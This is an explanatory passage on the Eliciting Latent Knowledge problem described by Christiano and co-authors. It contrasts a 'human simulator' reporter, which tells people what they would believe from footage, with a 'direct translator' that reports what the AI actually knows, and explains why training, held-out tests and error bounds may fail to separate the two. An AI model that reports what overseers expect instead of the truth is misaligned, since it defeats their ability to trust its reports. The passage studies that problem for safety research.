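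If even one successful trick gets into the training data with the label "yes", the human simulator fits perfectly and the direct translator does not. The developers can try to prevent this by using only footage that people are certain to judge correctly. Both reporters then fit, so which one training produces depends on the prior odds.

It is hard to say which of the two those odds favour. The human simulator needs a model of how people interpret footage. The direct translator needs a procedure for translating the AI's representation into human concepts, which may be short if the AI represents the vault much as people do and very long if it does not. Christiano and his co-authors considered several ways to make training favour the direct translator, such as penalising complex or slow reporters, and described a situation in which each could fail.

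An ordinary held-out test would not help, because the same kind of people supply its labels and the human simulator predicts them perfectly. The bound on error does not apply either, because the developers have removed all the footage that could fool people from the training data. They could stage some thefts themselves, so that they know the truth when the people watching do not. This would distinguish the two reporters, but only for tricks that the developers can think of and carry out.
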